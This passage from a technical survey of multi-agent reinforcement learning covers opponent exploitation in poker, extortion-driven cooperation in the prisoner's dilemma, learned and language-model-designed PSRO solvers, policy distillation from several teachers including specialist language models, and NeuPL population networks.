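| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
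| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Access to past hands roughly doubled the agent's winnings. With those hands hidden, it did no better against the new players than equilibrium play. AlphaExploitem also did better than agents that had trained against the same opponents without the extra network, so the varied pool of opponents alone doesn't explain the gain. But most of the new players were variations on familiar styles, such as a milder maniac, so they were a fairly easy test of generalisation.

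AlphaExploitem finished slightly below break-even against an equilibrium player, as did an agent trained only in the league. The drawback of adapting is clearer in *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026). The paper trained a network on a blend of equilibrium play and best responses, with more weight on the best response when the opponent was more exploitable. It then compared the network with equilibrium play on the same deals of Leduc poker.

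Across 12 flawed opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play. Most of this came from a gain of 0.821 against an extreme maniac. Without that opponent, the average gain is 0.041. StratFormer gained against all six of the most exploitable opponents but did worse than equilibrium play against four of the other six. Its largest loss was 0.171, against a player that called slightly too often, and it lost 0.050 against an equilibrium player. Mild flaws are probably harder to identify and less profitable to exploit, so StratFormer loses more when it guesses wrong than it gains when it guesses right.

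Nearly all the test opponents in both studies kept to a fixed strategy. An opponent that learns is harder to exploit, because each use of a strategy also shows the opponent how it works. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) explains that a strategy's past wins can therefore overstate its chance of winning the next game. The poker program Libratus, for instance, adapted during a 120,000-hand match by using the breaks to compute new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

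### From extortion to cooperation

If an agent adapts to its opponent, the opponent can steer it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this weakness can lead agents to cooperate, even though each maximises only its own reward.

The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players score 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator −1. Half of an agent's matches were against another learning agent. The other half were against fixed players with random strategies, each defined by its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from play alone which kind of opponent they faced.

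The learning agents ended up cooperating with one another. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in steps:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against the fixed players. It learned to identify each one during the match and move to a best response.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate while it defected often enough to take the larger share.
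3. **Cooperation.** They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each got the other to cooperate more within a match, and training then reinforced the cooperation.

In a simple form of extortion, the extorter always defects after its opponent defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates. In a long match, an opponent that always defects scores about 0 per round. One that always cooperates averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and no other strategy does better. An adaptive opponent will therefore learn to cooperate, and the extorter will average 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

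If two players both follow this rule, they soon reach a round in which both defect, and neither cooperates again, so both score about 0. Either could do better by cooperating more, because the other rewards cooperation.

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players from the mix of training opponents, the agents learned to defect. The same happened when they kept the fixed players but told each agent who its opponent was. In both cases, the agents didn't need to work out their opponent's strategy during a match, so they didn't develop the habit of adapting that makes extortion possible.

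The last step was also unstable with one of the two learning algorithms. Some pairs of extortionate agents began to cooperate and later fell back into defection. Partway through training, the agents also defected often against fixed players that didn't behave roughly like tit for tat. All this evidence comes from small networks playing one two-player game, so it's unclear whether a varied pool would have the same effect in more complicated settings.

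### Learning whom to train against

Researchers hand-designed the Nash, uniform and α-Rank solvers that choose training opponents in PSRO. In *Neural Auto-Curricula*, Feng, Slumbers and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to choose them instead. Their method runs PSRO for a fixed number of rounds with the network as the solver, measures the exploitability of the final mixture, and adjusts the network to reduce that exploitability. It repeats this on many games.

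The adjustment is difficult because the network's early choices affect every later policy. If each best response comes from a differentiable calculation, the method can work backwards through the rounds to find the effect of each weight. Otherwise, it tries random changes to the weights and estimates the direction in which exploitability rises as the average of

[*F*(*θ* + *σε*) − *F*(*θ*)] *ε* / *σ*

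where *θ* stands for the current weights, *ε* is a random direction, *σ* is the size of the change and *F* is the final exploitability. The weights then move the opposite way. This works with any training algorithm, but every value of *F* requires a complete PSRO run.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of game, including Kuhn poker and artificial payoff tables that combine skill with cycles. The learned solver did at least as well as PSRO with a Nash solver on four of them and slightly worse on repeated matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. Its advantage was larger when best responses were only approximate. The researchers attribute this to the Nash solver's reliance on exact best responses, whereas the learned solver's training accounts for what the learner actually learns.

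In one of the games, each policy is a point on a plane with several peaks, and a population needs policies on all of them to be hard to exploit. PSRO with a Nash solver found policies on only some of the peaks. The learned solver chose opponents that led new policies to every peak.

The solver also worked on games it wasn't trained on. After training on Kuhn poker, which has 2<sup>12</sup> deterministic policies, it achieved lower exploitability than PSRO on Leduc poker, which has up to 3<sup>936</sup>. A solver trained on the artificial tables also did well on larger tables and on a payoff table of AlphaStar policies.

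### A language model as the designer

It's hard to tell from a network's weights why its mixtures work. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for solvers written as ordinary code. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly has a language model rewrite one of the better ones. The model rewrote PSRO's solvers, not the policies that play the game. AlphaEvolve scored each version by its exploitability on four games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice.

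The search started from uniform weights and produced a solver called SHOR-PSRO. It has separate rules for choosing training opponents and for weighting the population when measuring exploitability. Both rely on a form of regret matching, which gives more weight to policies that have done well so far. Li and colleagues then reduced the solver to a much simpler version, PM-PSRO. For each player, it keeps a running total *D*<sub>*i*</sub> for every policy *i* and repeats two steps:

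*D*<sub>*i*</sub> ← *D*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ū*

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(*D*<sub>*i*</sub>, 0) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max(*D*<sub>*j*</sub>, 0)

Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the policy's payoff against the other player's current mixture, *ū* is the average payoff of all the player's policies, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the policy's new weight. The solver runs 1,000 repetitions, plus 20 for each policy after the first, and returns the average of the weights over all repetitions.

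In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock beats scissors for 2 points, both players start with equal weights. Against an even mixture, rock averages 1/3, paper 0 and scissors −1/3, so the first player puts all its weight on rock. Against pure rock, the second player's payoffs are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −2 for scissors, which average −1/3. Subtracting that average from each payoff gives totals of 1/3, 4/3 and −5/3, so the second player plays rock a fifth of the time and paper otherwise.

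To this core, SHOR-PSRO adds extra weight for recent gains, a small bonus for rarely used policies, and a share of the mixture for policies that currently do best. During training, that share falls from 30% to 5% over the first 75 rounds. Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes by changing it and measuring exploitability again. The table shows their results converted to multiples of SHOR-PSRO's exploitability on typical games, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

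| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Four games used in the search | 14 other games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove regret matching | 196 | 19 |
| Use the evaluation rule for training too | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Remove the share for the best policies | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| Use the training rule for evaluation too | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Replace the solver with PM-PSRO | 1.09 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from regret matching. The share for the best policies helped slightly on the games used in the search and hurt slightly on the others, which suggests overfitting. The special evaluation rule made results worse even on the games used in the search, so the language model had added complexity that helped on neither set of games.

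Both solvers ranked in the top three on all 18 games and first on 12 of them, compared with Nash, uniform, α-Rank and other established solvers. They also beat the established solvers on thousands of random games with three to five players. However, 11 of the 14 other games were further versions of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice. All the experiments used exact payoffs and exact best responses, and the largest game had only about 350,000 distinct decision situations. It's therefore unknown whether the new solvers would keep their advantage when neural networks learn the best responses, which is where the learned solver of Feng and colleagues helped most. Li and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches and reported only one search run.

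They also used AlphaEvolve to improve counterfactual regret minimization, a method that applies regret matching at every decision instead of building a population. Again, a simplified version did better on the other games, with about 24% lower exploitability, although it was about six times as exploitable on the games used in the search. The most important rule the search found leaves the first 500 iterations out of the final average. Without this rule, exploitability on the other games was about 100 times higher. But the search scored every program after 1,000 iterations, so 500 may be tailored to runs of that length. In a run of fewer than 500 iterations, the rule would leave nothing to average.

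## Distilling several policies into one

Fictitious play and PSRO produce a mixture of policies, and a league often does too. A single student network distilled from these teacher policies takes fewer resources to run, but it may play in ways that none of the teachers would.

### The distillation loss

The standard loss compares teacher and student in every state *s* in the training data and adds up the differences:

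*L* = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> KL(*p*<sub>*s*</sub> ‖ *q*<sub>*s*</sub>), with KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and student's action probabilities. The loss weights each action *a* by the teacher's probability, so mistakes on the actions the teacher is most likely to take increase the loss the most.

A policy network first gives every action a score *z*, then makes its probability proportional to e<sup>*z*/*T*</sup>. The temperature *T* is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. Ananda Kumar works through an example with three moves:

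| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, *T* = 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Teacher's probabilities, *T* = 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Student's scores | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Student's probabilities, *T* = 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At *T* = 2 the loss for this state is about 0.06. The teacher's second and third choices together have a third of the probability, compared with 13% at *T* = 1, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks them. A higher temperature also makes the updates smaller, so Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who gave distillation its name, multiplied the loss by *T*².

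*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) applied the method to agents that had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. These teachers estimate the future reward of each action instead of giving probabilities, and the estimates are often very close together. If two actions are worth 2.00 and 1.98, a temperature of 1 gives them almost equal probability. The researchers therefore used a temperature of 0.01, which here gives the better action a probability of 88%.

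They also tried two simpler losses. One trains the student to match the teacher's estimates, and the other trains it to predict only the teacher's best action. The table gives the student's score as a percentage of the teacher's.

| Game | Match the estimates | Best action only | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34% | 78% | 95% |
| Freeway | 99% | 101% | 104% |
| Pong | 94% | 95% | 101% |
| Q*bert | 122% | 148% | 155% |

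Matching the estimates did worst because a squared error hardly registers the small differences that decide which action is best.

Students could be much smaller than their teachers. Over ten games, students a quarter of the size outscored their teachers on average, and students with 4% of the parameters still reached 84% of the teachers' score. Rusu and colleagues also distilled all ten teachers into one larger network, which reached 89% of their score, with results ranging from 32% in Space Invaders to 155% in Seaquest. That network had a separate output layer for each game and was always given the game's identity, so its teachers never gave conflicting targets for the same state. Policies from a tournament all play the same game and often do give conflicting targets.

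### When teachers disagree

Suppose two teachers play different mixtures of rock, paper and scissors in the same state. A student can minimise its average KL divergence from them in either direction, and the choice of direction affects the policy it learns.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Teacher B | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| Student, forward KL (teacher ‖ student) | 35.5% | 29% | 35.5% |
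| Student, reverse KL (student ‖ teacher) | 18.3% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

Forward KL heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to actions that a teacher plays often, so the best compromise is the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities. Reverse KL penalises it for playing actions that a teacher almost never plays, so the best compromise is the geometric mean of those probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%. In rock-paper-scissors, this can make paper the student's most likely move even though neither teacher plays it most often.

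Reverse KL is also often called "mode-seeking", which describes its effect when a student is too simple to match its target. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and the student can only learn a single bell curve of steering angles. Forward KL leads it to learn a wide curve centred on the tree, while reverse KL leads it to learn a narrow curve on one side. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites this property as a reason for using reverse KL to merge five specialist language models.

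### Whose states the student learns from

Rusu and colleagues took all their training data from the teachers' own play. A student trained this way may make a mistake that leads to a state the teachers never visit, and then make more mistakes because it has had no training there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the student errs with probability *ε* in the states its teacher visits. The student's total loss can then exceed the teacher's by as much as *n*²*ε*, because it can err at any of the *n* steps and an error can spoil every later step. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is an extra loss of up to 10.

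If the student instead errs with probability *ε* in the states it visits itself, the bound is *unε*, where *u* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When *u* is 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. But in a game where even the teacher can't recover from one blunder, *u* can be as large as *n*, and then the bound is no better than before.

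DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues proposed, first trains the student on the teacher's play. The student then plays, and the teacher labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have chosen. The developer adds these examples to the data, retrains the student on all of it, and repeats the process. Training on states the student reaches is called on-policy distillation, while training on recorded teacher play is off-policy.

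For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In on-policy distillation the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The student's reward for a token is

ln *p*(token) − ln *q*(token)

If the student chose a token with probability 50% and the teacher gives it 25%, the reward is −0.69, and the token becomes less likely. The average of this reward over the tokens the student might choose is the negative reverse KL, so on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL.

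The two choices are separate, though. One method in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL on the student's own answers. The researchers first trained experts on board games through self-play and turned the experts' searches into written reasoning. The teacher was a frozen copy of the language model that could also read this reasoning. Training on data from these experts raised the small model Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in an unfamiliar game from 15% to 45%. It also raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, although the experts had only played games.

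### The averaging problem

A student can match its teachers' average probabilities in every state and still fail to reproduce their mixture. Suppose a match has two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Teacher A plays rock twice, teacher B plays paper twice, and the mixture picks one teacher at random for each match.

| | Rock, rock | Rock, paper | Paper, rock | Paper, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of A and B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
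| Student that averages move by move | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Student that remembers its first move | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The averaging student plays a mixed pair in half of its matches, which neither teacher ever does. In this game, that happens to make it harder to exploit. An opponent that sees the first move can win an average of 1.5 points per match against the mixture but only 1 against the averaging student. In a strategy game, though, the student might prepare for an early attack and then switch to a plan for a long game, which could easily be worse than following either plan throughout. The teachers' match results therefore don't predict how well such a student will do.

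A student can avoid the problem by weighting each teacher by how likely it was to have made the student's moves so far. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give the rule as

*σ*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) *π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*)

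where *σ*(*s*, *a*) is the student's probability of action *a* in state *s*, *π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is teacher *i*'s, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the teacher's weight in the mixture. The remaining term, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*), is the product of the probabilities with which teacher *i* would have made each of the player's own earlier moves. After the student has played rock, *x* is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the student plays rock again.

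The weights shift more gradually if the teachers also randomise. For example, teacher A might play rock 80% of the time and teacher B might play it 20% of the time, with both playing paper otherwise.

| Student's own moves so far | Weight on A | Chance of rock next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| rock | 80% | 68% |
| rock, rock | 94% | 76% |
| rock, paper | 50% | 50% |

A developer can avoid computing these weights by drawing a teacher from the mixture, recording a whole match, repeating this many times and training the student on all the recorded moves. Each teacher's moves in a state then appear in the data as often as that teacher reaches the state. However, the student's input must include its own earlier moves, or it can't distinguish these states.

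On-policy distillation can bring the problem back. If the student plays rock and the developer then queries both teachers and weights their answers equally, the targets for the next move are half rock and half paper, even though B would never have reached that state. The developer can fix this by weighting the teachers by the rule above or by giving the student an input that identifies which one to copy, as in a conditional network.

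### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver used the rule to bring fictitious play to neural networks. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each agent has two networks. The first learns a best response to its opponents by reinforcement learning. The second, the average-policy network, learns to imitate everything the first has played during training. In Leduc poker, the agent chose a policy before each game, using its best response in 10% of games and its average policy in the rest. Only moves from best-response games were stored for the second network to imitate.

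That memory held 2 million moves. The researchers filled it by reservoir sampling, which gives early and late moves an equal chance of being kept. When they kept only the most recent moves, training diverged.

The average policy approached a Nash equilibrium in Leduc poker. DQN, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train the Atari teachers, produced a highly exploitable policy. Heinrich and Silver also trained a network on the average of DQN's play, but this average didn't approach equilibrium either. They think DQN's experience was too narrow because its agents never played their average policies against one another during training.

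In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, a version of the agent that always took the average policy's most likely action lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the three best programs from a 2014 competition. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. Against one of the programs, this version lost about 20 thousandths per hand, while the unmodified average policy lost about 50.

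### Alpha-Kitten

Ananda Kumar's *Alpha-Kitten*, published in November 2026, uses the card game Exploding Kittens to test whether a student benefits from varied teachers. A player who draws the Exploding Kitten without holding a Defuse card loses. Luck matters a lot, and the player who moves first wins 63% of games between trained agents.

Ananda Kumar trained five teachers with different algorithms, each for 250,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. The sixth teacher was a rule-based bot. The student had six output layers, called experts, on top of a shared network. Each expert copied one teacher, and a part of the network called the gate chose two experts for every move. Distillation first used 500 games between the teachers. The student then played 500 games, and each expert learned what its teacher would have done in the states that came up, as in DAgger.

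The student reached an Elo rating of 1054, compared with 1155 for its best teacher, which corresponds to losing about 64% of games to that teacher. Two things may explain much of this gap. Distillation didn't train the gate, so the student had not yet learned which experts to use. One of the teachers was also very poor, because its training had diverged and it had come to favour moves from games it had lost.

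The student then played 1.25 million games in a league. Ananda Kumar compared five recipes, running each once with GRPO and once with PPO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms. Evaluating the agents took another 1.33 million games. The best 20 agents played each other in a playoff and also played two mid-sized open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B.

| Recipe | Agents in the playoff | Average playoff rank | Language models' win rate against them |
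|---|---|---|---|
| Six varied teachers | 5 | 14.0 | 14.8% |
| The same, with more fixed opponents | 3 | 17.7 | 7.3% |
| Six checkpoints of the GRPO teacher | 9 | 5.4 | 11.6% |
| Six checkpoints of the PPO teacher | 1 | 18.0 | 13.0% |
| No distillation | 2 | 10.0 | 12.4% |

Agents that started from six GRPO checkpoints did much better in the playoff than those with varied teachers. The two groups also had different opponents in the league, so variety may not be the reason. The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered more than variety. In an earlier round robin among 50 agents, the average rank was 12.6 for the GRPO recipe, 20.0 for varied teachers and 33.2 for the PPO recipe, even though the PPO teacher was a stronger player than the GRPO teacher, with a rating of 1155 against 1078. The GRPO teacher was the easiest to copy, with a final KL divergence of 0.003, which may have helped the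 agents that learned from it.

The agents trained without distillation ranked ahead of three of the four distilled recipes, which gives little reason to think that distillation helped in general. However, these agents too had different league opponents, only two of them reached the playoff, and each recipe used only one random seed.

Fixed opponents made agents harder for outsiders to beat but weaker in the playoff. This trade-off is easier to isolate because the first two recipes differ in a single setting. In the second, the system considered only fixed opponents, not copies of the learner, for at least 40% of its choices. Those fixed opponents included the random player and the rule-based bot, so the two language models are the only real outsiders in the test, and neither was a strong player. Although both models' prompts explained the game's strongest move, which passes an attack back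 with two extra turns, the models used it in only 0.6% and 3.7% of their attacks, compared with 32% for the trained agents.

The teachers' variety had little effect on the final play. With varied teachers, the two experts the gate chose preferred different moves in 17% of states, compared with 6% for the GRPO recipe. But the gate usually gave one of them most of the weight, and using two experts instead of one changed fewer than 3% of moves under every recipe.

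The champion depended on how wins were counted. In the 50-agent round robin, one agent with varied teachers had the highest win rate but ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. In the playoff, it ranked second by rating but ninth by opponents beaten, because it won big against some agents and lost narrowly to most of the others.

Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a cycle. Chance could explain this, since 25% of trios would form cycles if all the agents were equally strong. But the lower-rated agent clearly won in 26 of the 190 pairs, and chance would account for only about five of those.

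### Merging specialist language models

Several language-model developers now train separate specialists from one starting model and distil them into a single student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process with experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. All three projects use on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

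Solar Open 2 sends each prompt to exactly one teacher, which is common practice. Because the student learns from only one teacher on any given prompt, the averaging problem hardly arises. However, all the skills still share the student's weights, so an update for one skill can damage another.

Developers also choose how much of the teacher's output to use. Using only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote takes the least compute. DeepSeek-V4 compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the entire vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that leaving out the teacher's probabilities for other tokens may do more harm when there are many teachers.

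Reported results of merging vary widely. *MOPD* (2026) found that the student closed 91–95% of the gap to its teachers in every domain. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains. The student's training normally also includes rewards for good results, so copying the teachers may not account for all of its success.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, had less success with a 3-billion-parameter model and teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following.

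| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.67 |
| One student, three teachers | 28.05 |
| Three students, one teacher each | 31.55 |
| The three teachers | 32.35 |

The single student gained only 36% of what its teachers had gained, although each teacher could pass on most of its skill to a separate student. Gao and colleagues first suspected that the teachers conflicted, so they had all three score every token. The highest and lowest of the three probabilities typically differed by about 13%. They differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.6% of tokens. Training without the tokens on which the teachers differed most lowered the student's score.

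The main problem was an imbalance in the training data. Instruction following made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other domains. Gao and colleagues gave the three domains equal weight, then shifted weight towards those where the student was furthest behind. They also kept the student's probabilities current between updates. With these changes, the single student scored 31.24 and achieved 83% of the teachers' gain.

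*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite imbalance, with instruction following supplying 94% of the initial update in a 4-billion-parameter model. The difference probably comes from how the two groups averaged the loss. Gao and colleagues averaged over all tokens, which favours long answers, while Li and colleagues averaged within each answer first, which removes that advantage. Their instruction-following teacher also gave much more variable feedback than the others.

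At all three model sizes tested, a student distilled from three teachers scored no higher than the best student distilled from one. Averaging the teachers' probabilities for every prompt didn't solve the problem. Rescaling the feedback to a similar spread in each domain raised scores by 1.2 to 2.4 points, mostly because it shrank the feedback from the instruction-following domain.

### The cost of on-policy distillation

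On-policy distillation takes a lot of compute because the student has to write new answers throughout training. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tested whether the results justify that compute. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on recorded teacher answers that were successful, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

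With an 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation and fine-tuning both recovered 98–99% of the teachers' gains. On-policy distillation used 15 times as much computing as fine-tuning for one set of tasks and 23 times as much for the other, not counting the computing needed to record the teachers' answers. When Xie and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, better data and tuning raised the fine-tuned model's score from 23.8 to 32.1, compared with 32.6 for on-policy distillation. In two of the three other studies they repeated, on-policy distillation kept a lead of almost 3 points.

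The experiments of Li and colleagues point the same way. At every size, fine-tuning on recorded answers gave better scores than any of their on-policy methods. But it also used longer answers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

On-policy distillation does seem to disturb the student's other abilities less than fine-tuning when the teachers are much larger. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on agentic tasks with 8-billion-parameter teachers. With fine-tuning, the student recovered 99% of the teachers' gains but lost 14.8 points on unrelated benchmarks. With on-policy distillation, it recovered only 73% but lost 3.3 points. Compounding errors evidently didn't hold fine-tuning back on the tasks it was trained for, so avoiding them, the main reason to train on the student's own states, may matter less here than the theory suggests.

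Merging the networks directly takes even less computation. The developer subtracts the starting model's weights from each specialist's, scales the differences and adds them all to the starting model, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, merging recovered 99% of the gains with the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% with the 1.7-billion one, and it did worse when the specialists' skills overlapped.

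Merging can also prepare a student for distillation. *MOPD* reports that training is stable only if the teachers come from the same starting model. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) describes a student that learned well from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning but struggled with two fine-tuned on examples. Starting from merged weights brought the student closer to all its teachers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also starts the student from merged weights, and uses a frozen copy of the merged model as an additional teacher so that the student doesn't lose skills that no specialist covers.

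## One network that holds a whole population

To keep a student from averaging its teachers' strategies, a developer can train a conditional network, which takes an extra input naming a strategy and plays that strategy. AlphaStar's build-order input did this with strategies taken from human games. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) used the idea in *NeuPL* to fit a whole PSRO population into one network without training separate teachers first.

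### How NeuPL works

In NeuPL, short for neural population learning, the name of a policy is the mixture of opponents it trains against. The names are the rows of a table called an interaction graph, and each row gives one policy's chances of meeting each of the others. Suppose the network has room for four policies in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the first always plays rock, and a Nash solver sets the rows. The graph ends up like this:

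| Policy | Chance of meeting policies 1, 2, 3, 4 | What it learns to play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (never trains) | rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | paper |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | scissors |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | anything, since every reply averages zero |

Given the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the network plays scissors. All the policies train at once, in a loop:

1. The system picks one of the distinct policies at random and draws its opponent from that policy's row.
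2. The same network plays both sides, with a different name as input on each side.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the network to improve the first policy's results.
4. A small second network learns to predict the payoff between any two policies, which saves playing a full round robin. In the experiments, 30% of matches paired policies at random to keep these predictions accurate.
5. Every so often, the solver recalculates each row as the Nash mixture of the policies above it.

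Nobody has to decide when to add a policy. As long as policy 2 loses to rock, the Nash mixture of the first two policies is all rock, so row 3 is identical to row 2. The network then gets the same input for policies 2 and 3, so they are the same policy. Once policy 2 beats rock, row 3 changes and a third policy begins to develop.

PSRO developers have to decide when to stop training each policy, and stopping too early freezes a weak one into the population. NeuPL keeps improving the old policies alongside the new ones. Its policies also share skills, because they all use the same early stages of the network, which process observations and store information about the match so far. The policy's name enters only at the last stage, where the network selects an action.

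### Running with scissors

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments in running-with-scissors, a game in which two players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors. Each player sees only a 4×4 patch in front of it. The match ends when one player tags the other or after 500 steps, and their inventories decide the result as in rock-paper-scissors.

The first three policies each specialised in one item. The fourth beat any mixture of the first three by watching what its opponent was collecting and countering it. The fifth learned to deceive the fourth.

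To test whether shared skills mattered, the researchers froze Nash mixtures of the first two, four or seven policies and trained new agents to beat them. Some agents started from random weights. Others started with the early parts of the population's network, saved at various points in its training. Against the two-policy mixture, agents starting from scratch also found a counter, but more slowly. Against the stronger mixtures, they failed despite long training, while agents with the transferred parts succeeded. Those parts came from the same training run as the opponents, so they may have encoded a good deal about those particular opponents as well as general skills such as navigation.

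Liu and colleagues also compared a NeuPL population of eight policies with PSRO populations of the same size. NeuPL's population scored higher on relative population performance than every PSRO population, including those trained with twice as many updates. Starting each new PSRO policy from the previous one instead of from random weights didn't help, so NeuPL's advantage probably doesn't come only from a better starting point. Relative population performance doesn't cover newly trained attackers, however.

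The number of distinct policies levelled off at about 12, even when the network had room for more, and adding policies beyond eight changed the population's exploitability little. The researchers suspect that reliable counters become too hard to find after 12. That number depends on the network and the learning algorithm as well as the game, so it doesn't measure how many strategies running-with-scissors contains.

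In a simulated two-on-two football game, where skill matters more than style, the solver mostly matched each policy against the one just before it, so NeuPL nearly reverted to self-play.

### Naming a belief instead of a strategy

NeuPL's network accepts any mixture as input, but it has trained only on the few in its graph. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) also trains it on mixtures drawn at random from all possible ones. A user can then enter a belief about the opponent, such as "80% likely to be policy 2". The network plays a good response to that belief and adjusts as the match goes on. A user with no idea who the opponent is can enter equal weights.

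In running-with-scissors, the network with equal weights did far better against random mixtures than the population's Nash mixture did. The Nash mixture picks one policy before the match, whereas the adaptive network can gather information about its opponent first. In a five-card version of Goofspiel with hidden bids, the two did about equally well, presumably because every card a player spends to learn about the opponent already affects the score. When the researchers gave the network the true mixture, it came close to the exact best response.

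Without the extra training on random mixtures, the network with equal weights did poorly against a separately trained population. It also did worse when trained only on random mixtures. The Nash mixture still has one advantage, because it can't lose on average to any mixture of the same population.

### Keeping old strategies in place

A drawback of sharing one network is that an update to one policy can change the others. NeuPL's convergence proof assumes that a policy stops changing once its own opponents have. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) gives a small game in which this assumption fails. Player 1 picks left, middle or right, and player 2 sees the choice and scores by picking something else. If player 1 always picks left, player 2 learns to avoid left but never learns what to do after middle or right. Its behaviour there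 is arbitrary and can shift with every update to the shared weights. A later version of player 1 that tries middle then trains against an opponent whose response can keep changing.

The problem doesn't arise if every policy regularly encounters every situation, which is probably true of running-with-scissors. For other games, Liu and colleagues developed NeuPL-JPSRO, a version of Joint PSRO that adds strategies one round at a time:

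1. The system freezes a reference copy of the network.
2. Each player trains a new best response against the frozen strategies. The new policy reuses the shared early stages and has its own output stage.
3. While it trains, the shared network learns to reproduce it by distillation under a new name. The names are now lists of numbers that the network learns along with its weights.
4. A KL penalty keeps each older strategy close to its behaviour in the reference copy.
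5. The solver computes a new coarse correlated equilibrium from predicted payoffs, and the next round begins.

After the first round, at least half of the training matches involve only existing strategies, so that the network retains them. If distillation and the penalty worked perfectly, the method would be equivalent to Joint PSRO and have the same guarantee of convergence. With neural networks both are approximate, so the researchers tested the method on six small games that they could solve exactly. NeuPL-JPSRO approached equilibrium about as fast as Joint PSRO with exact best responses, and in some games one network represented as many as 64 strategies per player.

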